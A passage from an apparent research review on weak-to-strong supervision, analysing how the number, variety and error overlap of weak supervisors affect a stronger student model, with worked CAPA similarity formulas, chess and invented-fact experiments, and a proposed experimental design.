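The same researchers varied how the supervisors differed. One set consisted of three networks with different architectures (AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet) trained on the same data. Another consisted of AlexNets trained on data from different camera locations, hospitals or periods, with five supervisors for Camelyon17 and seven for each of the other two datasets. The table gives averages over the three shifted image datasets, in percent.

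| Supervisors | Supervisors' mean accuracy | RAVEN student's accuracy | PGR, equal weights | PGR, RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, different seeds | 45.6 | 52.0 | 10.4 | 16.1 |
| Three, different architectures | 42.0 | 46.0 | 3.3 | 9.7 |
| Five or seven, different training data | 47.4 | 51.2 | 5.5 | 10.5 |

At first sight, variety seems to hurt. The sets that should be more varied have lower PGRs, and the set whose supervisors were trained on different data does worse despite having more supervisors. With the same number of supervisors, differing only in their seeds, RAVEN's PGR was 19.3.

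But the sets of supervisors differ in more than variety. The three architectures were less accurate on average, by 3.6 points overall and by almost 8 on FMoW. The spread of their accuracies may also have been different, which affects whether RAVEN can find the best one. The paper does not report how much the errors overlapped within each set. It is therefore unclear whether the sets meant to be varied had less correlated errors, since networks with different architectures can learn the same mistakes from the same photographs.

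On the wildlife photographs, the supervisors' average accuracy strongly affects the comparison. The student whose seven supervisors had different training data scored 56.0 percent, and the student whose seven supervisors differed by seed scored 55.5 percent. Yet the first student's PGR was 5.4 and the second's was 22.1, because the first student's supervisors were already 53.8 percent accurate, about ten points better than the second's. On FMoW, PGR was higher with different architectures (14.2) and with different training data (11.6) than with three supervisors that differed by seed (10.1). The averages therefore don't show that variety hurts, and it may help.

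Learning the weights helped with every kind of supervisor. RAVEN's PGR was five to six points higher than with equal weights in all three sets. Jeon and colleagues report that its PGR was higher than the best rival method's by a relative 81 percent when the supervisors had different architectures and 24 percent when they had different training data. These figures compare training methods on the same supervisors, so they don't measure the value of variety.

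Lang and colleagues' debate experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of variety, because it always used four supervisors and changed only whether they read the same debate or separate ones. Using separate debates improved results by 0.4 to 0.8 points. This is moderately good evidence that variety helps, although the researchers did not report how much the supervisors' errors overlapped.

### Supervisors that differ from the student

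A supervisor can also differ from its student. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether such differences predict how much the student gains. Their similarity measure, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), extends the calculation above to soft predictions and to questions with more than two options.

The observed agreement is the probability that two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities:

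c_obs = average over questions of Σₒ p₁(o) · p₂(o)

The agreement expected by chance, for questions with m options, is

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (m − 1)

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The second term assumes that each model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. The similarity is then

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

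For instance, if two models each give the correct option an average probability of 0.7 on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.64, κ is 0.25. With two options and hard answers, this is the same formula as above, so the SciQ supervisors had a κ of about 0.39 with one another.

Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 language tasks, for 180 runs. They measured the similarity between student and supervisor, κ, before training the student, so that it could be used to predict the student's improvement. Students less similar to their supervisors improved more, with a correlation of −0.85 between κ and improvement.

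Part of this relationship comes from accuracy. If the supervisor is much better at a task than the untrained student, the student has more to learn from it. After controlling for the difference in accuracy, the correlation was −0.35. This is still statistically significant (p < 0.01), but it explains only about 12 percent of the remaining variation. The 180 runs also reuse the same seven models and 15 tasks. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown causation, which would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

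They also found that the untrained students averaged 75.1 percent accuracy, the supervisors 79.2, the students trained on weak labels 82.5 and the students trained on true labels 86.3. On test examples where the supervisor was wrong and the student trained on true labels was right, the student trained on weak labels was right 71.9 percent of the time, so it must have drawn on its own knowledge in those cases. Where the supervisor was right and the student trained on true labels was wrong, the student trained on weak labels was right 42.2 percent of the time.

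Goel and colleagues attribute the 42.2 percent to knowledge that the supervisor had and the student lacked. Some of it could be ordinary variation between training runs, since a second student trained on true labels would also get right some of what the first got wrong. A student that got right everything that either the supervisor or the student trained on true labels got right would score 89.2 percent, about three points above the usual ceiling.

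These experiments used one supervisor at a time, so they concern the difference between supervisor and student, not the differences among supervisors. Three copies of the same small model may all differ greatly from the student, yet the second and third add nothing. Three supervisors can also differ from one another while one of them makes almost the same mistakes as the student. The result could therefore help in choosing a supervisor, but not in deciding how many to use.

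Several supervisors could still provide more complementary knowledge than one, if the training method preserves it. Voting often discards that knowledge. For example, if two of three supervisors make the same mistake, the vote removes the third's correct label, which the student could have learned from. Routing and source tags at least keep that label available.

### Better models make more similar mistakes

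It may also be hard to find supervisors that are both accurate and varied. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on two difficult benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to the models in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even after CAPA's correction for accuracy.

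Harder questions explained little of this. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis suggested that changing the architecture may not add much diversity. Better supervisors may therefore also be more correlated with each other.

Shared preferences could cause a similar problem when supervisors judge answers. In a separate test with nine judges and 39 other models, judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. If similar supervisors favour the same kind of answer, averaging their judgements will not remove the bias.

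### Chess players below a rating limit

The chess experiments of Zhang and colleagues involve far more sources than any of these, since their training data came from a pool of about a billion online games, counted before they applied any rating limit. Whether a model surpassed the players it was trained on depended partly on the temperature τ, which controls how often it picks its most likely move. Sampling at temperature τ means raising each move's probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. If a model gives two moves probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it plays the first 60 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 69 percent at 0.5 and 98 percent at 0.1.

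The researchers tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5 and rated each model over 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. The models surpassed the best players in their training data only at low temperatures, where they act most like a majority vote.

In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues prove that variety is not always needed, because a model can surpass even a single expert if the expert's mistakes are random. For example, if a player finds the best move 70 percent of the time and otherwise moves at random, then with enough data the best move becomes the model's most probable choice in every position. Training on different players helps when each makes systematic mistakes, because one player's systematic mistake can look random in the combined data.

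Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of the model limited to 1500 to less varied data, but the rating limit also changes the players' average strength. The models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, so that might also be roughly the most a model this small can achieve when it has to work out the position from a written list of moves. The ratings alone are not enough to separate these explanations, which would require data sets whose players are equally strong but disagree by different amounts.

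### Experts with invented facts

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, gained this kind of control by inventing both the facts and the experts. They took the structure of a real database of facts, replaced the names with fictional ones, and gave each simulated expert a partly wrong copy. At a coverage of 0.2, each fact in an expert's copy has a 20 percent chance of being right, and otherwise it names the wrong person, country or other item of the same type. They then trained GPT-2 on short paragraphs written by all the experts.

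The researchers kept coverage and the total amount of text fixed while varying the number of experts. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20 percent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly when it gave its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

This is strong evidence that many sources can be far better than one at the same accuracy. But the experiment changes both the number of experts and how much their errors overlap, because adding experts spreads the errors in the text over more alternatives instead of repeating the same few wrong beliefs. Abreu and colleagues use the number of experts as a stand-in for uncorrelated errors.

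The size of the effect also depends on how many answers are possible. If 100 experts are each right 20 percent of the time, about 20 give the right answer. If the other 80 are spread over 40 wrong answers, each wrong answer gets about two votes, so the right answer wins. On a two-class question, all 80 would give the same wrong answer, and the vote would nearly always be wrong. Most of the weak-to-strong classification experiments on SciQ have two classes, so their supervisors make the same mistakes far more often than the experts did. GPT-2 also knew nothing about the invented facts before training, whereas a strong student is supposed to know something that its supervisors don't.

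A second experiment gave the experts specialties. Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and varied how strongly experts stuck to subjects they knew. An expert who is right about a share s of a cluster writes down each of its facts with probability

αs + (1 − α)

An expert who knows nothing about a cluster never writes about it when α = 1, but writes down a fifth of its facts when α = 0.8. The model could reach high accuracy even when each expert knew only a small part of the whole, as long as there were enough experts and α was high.

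For two experts a and b, the paper derives a condition that must hold if a model that samples from the mixture is to beat both of them:

E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0

Here r is an expert's expected score on an example, and g is the share of the training data for that kind of example that comes from the expert. The condition requires that each expert tends to supply more of the data where it is better. In most of the experiments with several weak supervisors, every supervisor labels every example, so gₐ − g_b is zero and the condition fails. Different specialties can then help only through low-temperature voting, learned weights or routing. In Liu and Alahi's experiments, the specialists' labels kept improving as supervisors were added, up to eight, and the method relied on the student to route the examples.

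### A design that would isolate variety

To isolate the effect of variety, an experiment must keep the number of supervisors and their accuracies fixed and vary only how their errors overlap. The effect could be large. The table gives figures, in percent, for three supervisors that are each 80 percent accurate on a two-class task.

| Where the supervisors are wrong | Agreement between any two | Accuracy of their vote |
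|---|---|---|
| Never on the same example | 60 | 100 |
| Independently of one another | 68 | 89.6 |
| All three on 10 percent of examples, and each alone on another 10 percent | 80 | 90 |
| Always in pairs, never alone or all together | 80 | 70 |
| Always on the same examples | 100 | 80 |

Two of the sets have the same pairwise agreement, but the accuracy of their votes differs by 20 points. Pairwise agreement is therefore not enough to measure useful variety, and an experimenter should also report how often the vote is right.

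With real models, one could train a pool of perhaps 60 small supervisors with different seeds, architectures and training data, and measure their accuracies and errors on a labelled set. One would then select many sets of three supervisors with nearly the same accuracies but low, medium or high overlap in their errors. Each set would label the same questions for the same student, and one would compare the student's accuracy with that of the supervisors' vote. The sets should also match in how similar their supervisors are to the untrained student, because results from Goel and colleagues suggest that this similarity alone could affect the gain.

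A companion experiment could use one, three, five and nine supervisors while holding their accuracy and overlap fixed. Both experiments should test simple averaging and a method with learned weights, such as RAVEN. Averaging depends on errors cancelling out, while learned weights may help mainly when the best supervisor improves. If all the supervisors are equally accurate, adding more doesn't improve the best one, so any gain has to come from combining them.
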